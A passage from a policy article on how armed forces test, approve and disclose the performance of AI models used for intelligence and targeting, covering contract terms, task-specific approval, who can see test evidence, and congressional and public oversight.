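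The Pentagon's contracts make the department's own testing more important. The January strategy requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so a company can warn that nobody has tested its model for choosing targets but can't forbid that use. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the department went from one supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

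No test can prove a language model safe for every request, which is the strongest objection to requiring proof before deployment. An army could meet that requirement more easily by approving a model for particular tasks. It might test whether the model correctly extracts place names and dates from 500 intelligence reports, approve it for that, and leave target recommendations unapproved until someone has tested them too. This would be slower than giving every user a general assistant, but someone could check the test result behind each approval.

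### Who can see the evidence

Even if an army carries out every test, the results may not reach the people who need them, though arrangements differ between programmes.

| | Can usually see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Training data, its own test results | Results of strikes, how analysts use the model |
| Military tester | Results on government test data and in exercises | The vendor's training data and rejected versions |
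| Commander | The approval and its conditions | Error rates for separate groups and places |
| Legislature | Reports required by law, secret briefings | Individual test results, unless it asks for them |
| Public | Policies, press releases, leaks | Almost all test results |

Contracts can change the first two rows. An army can require a vendor to hand over a data sheet, a model card and the results of failed versions, but these are much harder to obtain after the contract is signed. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that a company cannot materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a vendor could replace a model without notice and leave the army with test results for the old one.

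A commander needs to know where a model has failed and which conditions nobody has tested, but doesn't need every result. The approval for the forest would be misleading without a note that it doesn't cover a thaw.

In the US, Congress has required the department to report changes to Directive 3000.09, waivers of it, and the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements cover only systems within the directive's scope, so they don't apply to a decision support system that ranks a thousand targets a day. Members can hold hearings on such systems, and outside witnesses can explain the risk, but only the department can supply the error rates. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

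The public has the least information about these checks. The latest public version of the US joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018. The department publishes detailed guidance on how to test AI, but outsiders can't learn whether a particular system passed such a test.

Armed forces have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy. If an enemy learned that a recogniser finds only 41% of trucks in striped shadow, it would park its trucks there. This justifies withholding a list of weaknesses from the public, but not from a legislative committee or an independent inspector with security clearance. An army could still publish how many cases it tested, who checked the labels and how often the model wrongly flagged civilian vehicles overall. An enemy would gain little from this information, and outsiders need it to assess a claim that the software protects civilians.
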